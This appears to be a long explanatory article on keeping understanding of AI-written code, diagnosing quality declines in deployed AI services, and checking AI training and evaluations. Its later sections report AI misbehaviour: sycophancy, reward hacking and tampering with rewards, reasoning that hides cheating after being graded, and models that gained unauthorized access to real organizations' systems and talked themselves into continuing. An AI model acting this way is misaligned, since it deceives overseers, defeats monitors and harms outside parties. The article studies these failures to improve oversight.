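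The comparison with compilers is imperfect. Programmers can ignore the machine code and still work out what a program does from the code they wrote, because a programming language has exact rules. But a request in English leaves many choices open. If someone asks the agent to hold seats while customers pay, the agent has to decide whether to let one customer hold seats in two browser windows, and that decision might go unnoticed.

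One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees would deal with this by keeping the specifications and tests and having AI rewrite the program whenever necessary. The team would then need to understand only those specifications and tests. But they have to cover everything that matters, and even Bun's million checks missed 19 faults in its AI rewrite.

Relying on AI is riskiest when something fails in a new way. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether an agent can handle such a failure equally well when the people working with it don't know the system. If the ticket shop's program for releasing seats stopped, an agent with access to the logs would probably find the cause within minutes. Fixing the problem would be harder if two customers had paid for the same seat and the show started in an hour. The agent could find both payments, but someone would still have to know what the shop had promised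 its customers and which records were safe to change while sales continued.

One engineer told Lyu and colleagues that when people can't understand the AI-written code behind a bug, they give the bug to an AI and run the existing tests on its repair. In a follow-up survey of 80 people who build coding agents, 54% rated this approach effective, the lowest share for any of the 12 practices surveyed. New failures often involve something the existing tests don't cover, so passing them shows only that the repair hasn't broken what they do cover.

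An AI can also give a wrong explanation that sounds right. If someone asks why the shop holds seats for 12 minutes, an agent might reply that customers need time to type in their card details. If the shop's data shows that nearly everyone finishes typing within three minutes, cutting the hold to five looks safe, even if the hold is 12 minutes for another reason. Storey cites research by Shaw and Nave which found that people who accept AI answers with little scrutiny become more confident even when the AI is wrong.

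A team can often check an explanation of what the code does by running it, but it can check an explanation of why someone wanted it that way only if somebody remembers or has written it down. An agent should therefore cite the record its explanation comes from, or say that it is guessing.

Finally, the team may lose access to the AI if the supplier has an outage, raises its prices or withdraws the model. The engineer who expected old skills to come back might be right given a few weeks, but the team would need those skills during the outage. The worst case is that the AI depends on the system that has failed, as the monitoring tools did in the Apache incident. A second supplier, or a model the company can run on its own machines, would solve most of this problem. The company could test its backup by holding a failure drill with the usual AI switched off.

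People can probably stop learning most of the code line by line, but they still need to know what the system is supposed to do and how its main parts depend on one another. They also need enough practice with the system to judge whether a proposed repair is safe.

### What teams can do about it

Engineers have proposed many ways to keep that much understanding, but researchers have hardly tested them:

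| Practice | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes | More reviews, and slower delivery if people really read them | Engineers' advice |
| Explanation before merging | The author's time on every change | Careful readers report accepting fewer bugs, but this is only a correlation |
| Recorded intent | Little at the time of the decision, more to keep it current | Studies of design records and AI prompts show partial benefits |
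| Human owners | Each owner can follow only so much code | People understand code better if they wrote it or it follows shared conventions |
| AI review | Computing time, and some staff time to sort real faults from false alarms | It finds faults, but nobody has shown that it improves people's understanding |

One engineer quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues never generates more code than they can review in one sitting. This limit is sensible, but it works by slowing the agent down. If a team splits 20,000 lines into a hundred small changes and still merges them all in a week, it has just as much to read. Small changes are still useful because they make it easier to find and undo the one that caused a problem.

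Some teams have an agent quiz developers about new code and block the merge until they can explain it. At ten changes a day, a fifteen-minute explanation for each would take two and a half hours, so few teams will do this for every change. Developers can also get the explanation from an AI and repeat it. Storey warns that generated explanations can make a team appear to understand code when it doesn't.

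A reviewer can test whether an author understands the code by asking them to predict what it will do, which is harder to fake than an explanation. At the ticket shop, a reviewer could ask what happens if the bank approves a payment after the hold has expired, have the author answer without AI, and then run that case. If the author is wrong, they both find out before customers are affected.

Recording intent probably brings the most benefit for the least effort. A note such as "12 minutes because some banks need ten" takes a minute to write, and both people and agents can use it. Storey advises recording the reason when the team makes the decision, since it may be impossible to recover later. In Lyu and colleagues' survey, 84% of respondents said it was effective to turn recurring project knowledge into written instructions for agents, the highest figure for any practice. Written reasons have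 limits, though. The designers Karsenty studied found fewer than half of the answers they needed in such records, and in Chakrabarti's study, comments kept prompts short but did not increase the number of requirements met.

The human owner of part of a system must be able to answer for it, not just be listed as its owner. Latif and colleagues found that understanding depended on whether people had written the code or it followed the team's shared conventions, and that seniority made no difference. An owner should therefore write or restructure some of the code, even if an agent could do it faster. The engineers in Tavantzis and colleagues' review think strong ownership matters most for logins, payments, deleting data and changing a database's structure. Short-lived prototypes can do without it.

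AI review is the only one of these practices that can easily keep up with the volume of code, so it makes sense to use it on every change. Unlike human review, though, it doesn't result in a second person on the team knowing the code. A team could spend some of the time it saves on having people read the riskiest changes.

One engineer suggests an audit every three months to check whether these practices are working. The team picks the AI-written files that change most often and checks whether two people can explain each one. The ticket shop could start with the code that holds seats and ask those two people what would go wrong if somebody changed the 12 to a 5.

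## Finding faults in a deployed AI service

A team can understand every file of an AI service and still not know why its answers have become worse. Such a decline is also harder to notice than an ordinary outage. On February 10, 2026, a shortage of server capacity caused error messages for paying ChatGPT users, and OpenAI stabilized the service after about 105 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). A service whose answers are fluent but wrong slightly more often gives no error message, and the fault can last for weeks.

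### One request through the service

Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding agent why a test is failing. The harness adds the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions, and the stored context, including earlier messages, files the agent has read and some of its previous reasoning. It also sends an effort setting, which influences how long the model reasons before answering.

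A router then picks a group of servers, which run the model on specialized chips using instructions that a compiler produced for that type of chip. For each token, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token, and separate sampling code picks one. Safety filters may block the request or the answer. If the model calls a tool, such as a command that runs the failing test, the harness runs it, adds the result to the context and sends everything back for another turn.

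A fault in any of these parts may look the same to the programmer, who notices only that the agent seems less clever. Users usually blame the model. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness on 50 programming tasks, using the same model throughout. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens, and sometimes more than twice as many, without solving significantly more tasks. Every change that the researchers linked to a decline had passed the project's automated checks. The riskiest changes were to the code that manages context and the code that connects to the model.

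Fifty tasks are too few to show small differences between releases, and the choice of model still has a large effect on results. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that two agents with the same model but different harnesses had the same outcome on 85% to 93% of tasks, compared with 47% to 88% for two agents with the same harness but different models. The model is therefore a plausible cause of a fault that appears just after someone switches models, but a less likely one when the same model seems to get worse overnight.

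The parts also combine in many ways. A company that runs 4 models on 3 types of hardware, sells them through 3 channels and offers 3 effort levels has 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 configurations. Ten feature flags, switches that turn a piece of code on or off for some users, would multiply that by 1,024, to 110,592. Many of these combinations may never occur, but the company has to test a few and assume the rest behave the same way.

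### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sells access directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. In August 2025 users began complaining about Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three separate faults.

The first fault began on August 5, when the router started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

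The routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, follow-ups usually went there too. One user could therefore get poor answers throughout a conversation while a colleague noticed nothing. Customers on Bedrock and Vertex were much less likely to be affected. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, though the fix took longer to reach the cloud platforms.

On August 25, a wrong setting on the TPU servers introduced the second fault. The service occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

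Engineers first saw signs of the third fault in December 2024, when they noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token, even on the setting where the model should always choose it. They added a workaround, and in August 2025 they found what looked like the cause. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, which is so coarse that 40.09% and 40.12% round to the same value. To save time, the compiler converted some of these calculations to a more precise 32-bit format. The token ranked most probable could then differ between steps, and the token could be dropped altogether.

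On August 26, Anthropic released new sampling code that fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a fault in "approximate top-k", a fast way to find the most probable tokens. This method was supposed to make mistakes only among improbable tokens, but for certain models and numbers of simultaneous requests it sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the fault appeared depended on which calculations ran before or after approximate top-k, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

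Like the wholesaler's odd rounding rule, the workaround had a use that the engineers didn't know about when they changed the code. It would have been safer to release the new sampling code first and remove the workaround separately, so that any new fault could be traced to the removal. The engineers also still believed they needed the fast method, because the exact one had once been too slow. During the investigation they found that the exact method was now fast enough and switched to it.

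### Why the diagnosis took so long

Anthropic's early public notices show how its diagnosis grew. In one that Willison quotes, the company attributed 56.5 hours of poor answers from the model Opus 4.1 to a software rollout. In another notice quoted by Willison, it announced on September 9 that it had resolved two issues. Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added the model Opus 3 to the list of affected models. Finding real faults each time did not mean that engineers had found them all.

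Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. For example, if Claude puts a stray Thai word in some code, the code fails and Claude fixes it. The evaluation then records a success, even though a user would have lost time and seen something alarming.

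Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, especially ones that nobody had submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore often had a complaint but not the conversation it was about. The rules still seem worthwhile, since the company can make it easier for users to submit conversations they are unhappy with.

The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't appear to have a single cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's routine change to the routing.

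InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. The test Anthropic showed for the compiler problem only printed its results. Hearn criticized the company for planning more evaluations rather than unit tests. His criticism is fair because comparing the fast method's answers with the exact method's could have revealed errors directly. But a simple test might still have missed the fault, since it depended on the surrounding calculations.

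### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic began investigating another wave of complaints in March 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, again attributes them to three changes, this time in Anthropic's products rather than in the servers that run the models.

In one case, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium on March 4, because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. A message in the program explained the change, and most users kept the new default. But many users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7.

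This known change made another, unknown change easier to overlook. In April, while medium was still the default, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, answered a detailed complaint by pointing to intended changes and the settings that would undo them. Several people replied that they saw the decline even at high effort. Cherny asked them to send reports so the team could check whether the cause was a fault or normal variation. Claude Code had another fault at the time, though it may not explain everything those users saw.

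That fault dated from March 26. Claude's input on each turn normally includes its earlier reasoning, which records why it made previous changes. The service also keeps a temporary copy of the processed conversation to make requests cheaper and faster. If the user is inactive for an hour, the service discards this copy and has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic wanted to reduce this work by deleting old reasoning once, when the user came back. A bug made the service delete it on every later turn as well, keeping only the latest block of reasoning.

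Suppose a programmer returns from lunch and Claude works out that it mustn't change a certain function because the billing program depends on it. A few steps later, the service has deleted that reasoning, and Claude may change the function. Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic thinks the deletions also made some people reach their usage limits sooner than expected, because each one forced the service to reprocess more of the conversation.

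The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Reviewers had to understand both the change and how Claude Code, the programming interface and the model's reasoning worked together. Tests would have found the fault only if they resumed a session idle for more than an hour. Staff often used a different version from customers, and an unrelated experiment on internal servers made the problem harder to reproduce. Another change, to how the program displayed reasoning, happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took over a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10.

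Anthropic later gave the faulty changes to its AI code reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the fault when it could also read the related code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. This supports the idea that reviewers need to see more of the system. But the test covered only one known fault, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on ordinary changes.

The third change added a line to the system prompt, the kind of instruction that can easily become prompt debt. The line was released with Opus 4.7 on April 16 and set a limit of 25 words between tool uses and, in most cases, 100 words in the final answer. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations to see what each line did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

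Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how precise they were. If it ran many, one could easily show a drop by chance. The matching drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, and the line was easy to remove, so removing it was sensible even on weak evidence.

Some customers suspected Anthropic of quietly saving computing power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the company's early statements had implied nothing was wrong, which made people less willing to believe its later explanation. Anthropic said it never intentionally degrades its models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's outside audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, which found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Such logs can show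 that the agent's behavior changed, but not whether the company intended it. InfoQ also mentions complaints that Claude Code passes some tasks to a smaller model, which users can see only in detailed logs.

### Why small losses escape

Suppose an agent completes 70% of a company's test tasks and the next version completes 67%. The company wants at least an 80% chance of detecting this drop, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of independent tasks it needs for each version is:

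n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,760

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The middle part measures how much the pass-or-fail results vary by chance, and 0.03 is the drop. Because the drop is squared, detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many tasks. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% takes only about 350 tasks.

The company can do better by giving both versions the same tasks, because a hard task tends to be hard for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference. The example assumes that a model gets the same score each time it attempts a question, but coding agents' scores vary. With the random variation from another example in the paper, its formula gives about 3,870 tasks if the company runs each once, or 1,260 if it runs each ten times.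 Running each task ten times takes 12,600 runs per version, so it helps a company that is short of tasks rather than computing power.

The tasks also have to be independent. Ten bugs from the same program may all be easy for the same reason. Miller found that treating every question as independent on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, made the uncertainty look a third of its actual size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations understate their standard errors, the usual measure of uncertainty, by 40% to 60%.

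Outsiders have even less information. In a Hacker News thread, Thariq, from the Claude Code team, confirmed a harness fault that lasted from January 26 to 28, 2026. A SWE-bench co-author, whose benchmark is a widely used set of programming tasks, commented there on an outside project that apparently tracked Claude Code by running 50 tasks once a day. The co-author would have run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. With 50 tasks, an agent whose true success rate is 70% will score between about 57% and 83% on most days.

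A fault that affects few requests is even harder to detect. Suppose the agent normally succeeds on 70% of tasks, but on only 50% when requests are sent to the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls by 0.16 percentage points, and detecting the drop would take about 1.3 million tasks per version. If 16% are misrouted, the rate falls by 3.2 points, and about 3,300 tasks per version are enough. This could help explain why Anthropic's misrouting attracted much more attention after August 29.

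But if engineers compare the two groups of servers directly, they need only about 90 tasks on each group. Knowing which server produced each answer can therefore be far more useful than a larger evaluation. Choosing which groups to compare is difficult. If the company with 108 configurations tests each one against the rest, it should expect about five false alarms when nothing is wrong.

### A model update that flattered users

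In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. This was a serious problem even though the service was running the model correctly. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

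Before OpenAI released the new model, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

Those results were a poor check for this fault. OpenAI's user trials also measured thumbs-up ratings and which answers people preferred, so a model that had learned to please raters would tend to do well however large the trial was.

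OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

### Narrowing down the cause

When users say an AI service has become worse, engineers first need examples they can trace. OpenAI made collecting them a priority in October 2025, after people complained that its coding agent Codex had declined. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a new feedback command that let engineers trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had run the model. They were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day.

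Engineers can then compare the date the complaints began with the dates of all recent changes, including routine ones such as Anthropic's routing change. They can also narrow the search by checking which users don't have the problem. The corrupted output of August 2025 didn't affect Bedrock or Vertex customers, which suggested that the fault was in Anthropic's own servers. In 2026, Anthropic quickly confirmed that its programming interface was working normally, so engineers could concentrate on the products built on it.

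The next step is to reproduce the problem while changing one thing at a time. OpenAI moved all its staff to the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 feature flags. It tested each type of hardware separately, found that some older machines did slightly worse, and stopped using them. It also compared the exact tokens reaching the model over several months and found two extra line breaks, which were harmless. A fault in the sampling code made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, but in under 0.25% of sessions.

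If a change looks suspicious and is easy to reverse, engineers should reverse it without waiting for proof. Anthropic could not reproduce the top-k fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. After a reversal, engineers should check that the complaints stop, and keep looking for the cause if they don't.

OpenAI's week-long investigation found several small problems but no single large cause. In January 2026 an outside engineer reported a fault the company had missed. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by johnzfitch, explains that since October 1 Codex had been removing certain settings from its environment at startup, before its own logging began. On some users' machines, programs that Codex ran could then no longer find fast mathematical libraries. They used slower ones without showing an error, and one calculation took 11 times as long.

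OpenAI thanked the engineer in its release notes. The complaints about Codex had started in mid-September, so this fault can't explain the first of them. It also affected only certain setups. But testing the model would never have found the fault, because the model was working normally. According to OpenAI's *fix*, programmers had added the faulty security measure because it "seemed like a prudent thing to do", not because of a known threat.

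### Whether the promised remedies would work

Many of these faults would have been easier to catch with a direct check than with a large evaluation:

| Fault | When users had it | Check that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | August 5 to September 4, 2025, longer on cloud platforms | Count ordinary requests that reach the million-token servers |
| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Search answers for characters from unexpected languages |
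| Wrong top-k results | August 26 to September 12, 2025 | Compare the fast method with the exact one under realistic loads |
| Deleted reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Resume an idle session and see what reasoning the program sends |
| Length limits | April 16 to 20, 2026 | Run a broad set of evaluations |
| Flattery | April 24 to 29, 2025 | Test for flattery, and let testers' doubts stop a release |

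A test for the deleted reasoning could set the computer's clock forward an hour, send three messages and look at what the program sends to the model. One run might be enough, instead of thousands of tasks. But someone has to think of the test, and no equally simple test exists for flattery or for a prompt that makes the model slightly worse at programming.

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on the servers that customers use. These are useful, but in 2026 the evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems. Testing the servers wouldn't find a fault in Claude Code, and testing Claude Code only in short sessions wouldn't find a fault that starts when the user returns from an hour's break.

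A company can find out how sensitive its evaluations are by testing them on faults it already knows. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how. The evaluator checks that the test finds no difference when a model is compared with itself, and that it detects a deliberately damaged version. The evaluator also decides beforehand how small a difference must be to count as harmless. On two small models, one optimization badly harmed answers to multi-step problems but hardly affected ordinary prose, so a company that tested only prose would have approved it. Anthropic could put its old faults back into a test copy of the service and see which ones its new evaluations detect.

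In 2026 Anthropic also promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code, and that it would release risky changes gradually, waiting longer before expanding them. Staff will find more faults if they also use it as customers do, with long breaks and large projects. Waiting helps only if something reveals the fault in the meantime. The 2025 misrouting affected under 1% of requests for more than three weeks before it grew, so a waiting period could easily have ended before anyone noticed the fault.

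Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing what each line does. Testing the removal of each line in a 40-line prompt, with 3,760 tasks per line, would take about 150,000 tasks per model. Anthropic will probably have to accept less precise results for most lines and save the large tests for those most likely to affect the quality of the work.

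OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the measurements look good. This addresses the failure in April 2025, when some testers had noticed a problem before the release. But testers will sometimes be wrong, and delaying a good update makes users wait for improvements. If OpenAI records testers' doubts before each release and compares them with what users later report, it can learn how much weight to give those doubts.

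## Checking that AI training and testing run as intended

OpenAI mistakenly trained GPT-4o to flatter people, and users noticed within days. Other mistakes in training or testing a model lead to no complaints. A company may intend to hide certain text from the program that scores its model, or to test the model on a machine with no internet connection, and learn months later that it didn't. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all disclosed mistakes of this kind in 2026.

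### What the reward is supposed to depend on

Companies train AI models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a program adjusts the model to make it more likely to do whatever earned a high score, or reward. A training environment is a task and a way to score attempts at it, and each attempt is called an episode. One environment might give the model a program with a failing test, let it edit the files, and give a reward of 1 if no test fails at the end. Other environments use a grader, a second AI model that reads the result and scores it.

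A model can earn the reward without doing the task, for example by deleting the failing test. Engineers call this reward hacking. The model's chain of thought often reveals it. For example, the model may have written that deleting the test would be easier than fixing the bug. OpenAI had a monitor read the reasoning and actions of an agent in training, and the monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to get around the tests. The agent had discovered two hacks that affected nearly all of its training environments.

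If the grader also reads the model's reasoning and takes off points for planning to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it. Cheating that it doesn't write about still makes the tests pass. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi argues that companies should train only on a model's final output, because they use its reasoning to detect misbehavior. Rewarding reasoning that looks good causes the same problem, since the model learns to write whatever the grader likes.

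Keeping a model's reasoning out of the reward doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays honest. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to reward hack despite instructions not to. One run included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its earlier behavior. The reasoning matched what the model did only in the run without the penalty. Two runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that a model's reasoning can stop being useful to companies for more than one reason.

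### Three companies that scored reasoning by accident

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the program that computed the reward. The same error had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two other cases. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4, an older model, also had its reasoning exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided how much it wanted to avoid this.

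Anthropic tries to avoid such training because it might teach a model to hide its real reasoning. According to Redwood, an AI safety research organization, Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk didn't depend much on being able to read their reasoning. That limits the damage to the argument but doesn't show whether the reasoning changed. Redwood had much less confidence in Mythos Preview's reasoning afterward. It also thought Anthropic should have reworked its process after the first technical error.

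Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, but he doesn't think these accidents are the main cause. Claude sometimes reasons in the answer itself, so training on answers may also affect what it writes in its reasoning.

Using a new program that scans training runs for graded reasoning, OpenAI found that it had accidentally shown graders the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had much effect. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence.

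OpenAI compared graders that were given the reasoning with graders that weren't, and found no clear difference in their scores. Its measure of how well a monitor can use a model's reasoning also stayed about the same during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this measure, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In other experiments, OpenAI tested how much training on reasoning it takes to change what models write. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than the training of any of the released models.

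Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI, and estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. It also described how these measurements could miss the harm. Suppose a model mentions wanting power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marks it down only in those, which are 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 episodes in every million. The average marks would hardly change, but over a very long training run the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the mistake had suppressed such statements.

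Some of OpenAI's reassurances relied on information it didn't publish, such as the size of the training run. Redwood therefore thought the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of cherry-picking its evidence.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from an accident at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable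 run where the scoring program couldn't see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant.

Google's model was cheating more, but its reasoning made it look as if it was cheating much less. OpenAI's findings probably differed because its reward depended less on the reasoning. Google's penalty applied directly to what the model wrote about shortcuts, while OpenAI's graders seem to have largely ignored the reasoning they received. The share of affected episodes alone is therefore a poor guide to the harm.

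### A month without changes

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the company's leak to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training environments. While investigating them, the company found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time. This was ordinary technical debt, but it affected what a model learned.

Anthropic was also producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated reviewers flagged suspicious ones, but people had to decide each case and began to fall behind. In February 2026, engineers noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. The engineers discarded three days of training, fixed the environments and restarted from an earlier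 version of the model.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. One group of engineers rebuilt the software so that every environment and reward now has to follow an agreed specification. They also added protections against scoring the model's reasoning. Meanwhile, the owners of individual environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process, and each repaired environment had to pass the new review before the company could train on it again.

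During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using, for reasons that included reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. This suggests that earlier reviews had missed many faults. The flagged environments did not necessarily all teach the model to cheat, because a broken task may teach it nothing.

Even with better detection, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer than necessary. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but a reviewer with a long queue and many false alarms is in much the same position as the engineers with alert fatigue whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed. Anthropic is making warnings harder to dismiss. It could also slip environments with known faults into the queue and count how often reviewers dismiss the warnings about them.

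To find out how much these faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked imitation company systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as badly. The experiment shows that training on enough faulty environments can make a model dangerous, but not what effect a few of them have among thousands of sound ones. Anthropic only suspects that faults it missed contributed to the incidents it disclosed that summer.

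### The test machines that were online

Those incidents came to light after OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached another company's systems. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin checking its own cybersecurity evaluations two days later. These evaluations test how capable a model would be of a real attack by having it look for a piece of secret information on a fictional company's network. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access.

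Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the second statement was false. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, the test machines could reach the internet, and neither company knew. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have gone online. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems, belonging to three organizations in all. Anthropic reached two of the organizations before publishing its report, and neither had noticed the access.

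Anthropic first used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Employees found those runs in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The runs included a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding those four again is some evidence that the method works, but Anthropic already knew what they looked like, and a different kind of incident might be harder to recognize.

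Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report argued that the company would probably have noticed seriously misbehaving models, partly because it monitors its transcripts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objects that Anthropic didn't notice these incidents until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. He also writes that all 141,006 runs had open internet access, whereas Anthropic said only that Claude could have obtained it. His objection is good even without that claim, because Anthropic concedes that its monitoring had a gap for evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward.

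### How the diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this to be what the model believed. In keeping with blameless postmortems, the company approached the repairs as if it were responsible.

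By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also behaved badly. It identified two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The new diagnosis relied partly on experiments in which engineers restarted a model partway through an incident, changed the evidence it saw, and watched what it did next. Mythos 5, which caused the most worrying incident, hardly changed its behavior when given clearer evidence that the environment was real, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Engineers also showed single pieces of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5.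 Without the rest of the history, the copies were much more likely to take this evidence as a sign of a real system.

The experiments also weakened one of the July report's more hopeful findings. An internal research model, the newest of the three in that report, had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, and Anthropic was cautiously encouraged. When engineers reran parts of that incident, the model usually continued the attack. The results for Opus 4.7 were better. It had identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it became much less likely to proceed when the engineers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

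Both diagnoses can be right. Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the machines had been offline, and a more careful model would have stopped when it found that they were online. As in the Apache incident, the harm required several conditions together.

The incidents also show a limit of relying on written reasoning. Anthropic tested a new monitor, which reads reasoning after the fact, on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitor would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as a simulation. There is no evidence that accidental grading caused the biased reasoning, and Anthropic found no single root cause for it. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior.

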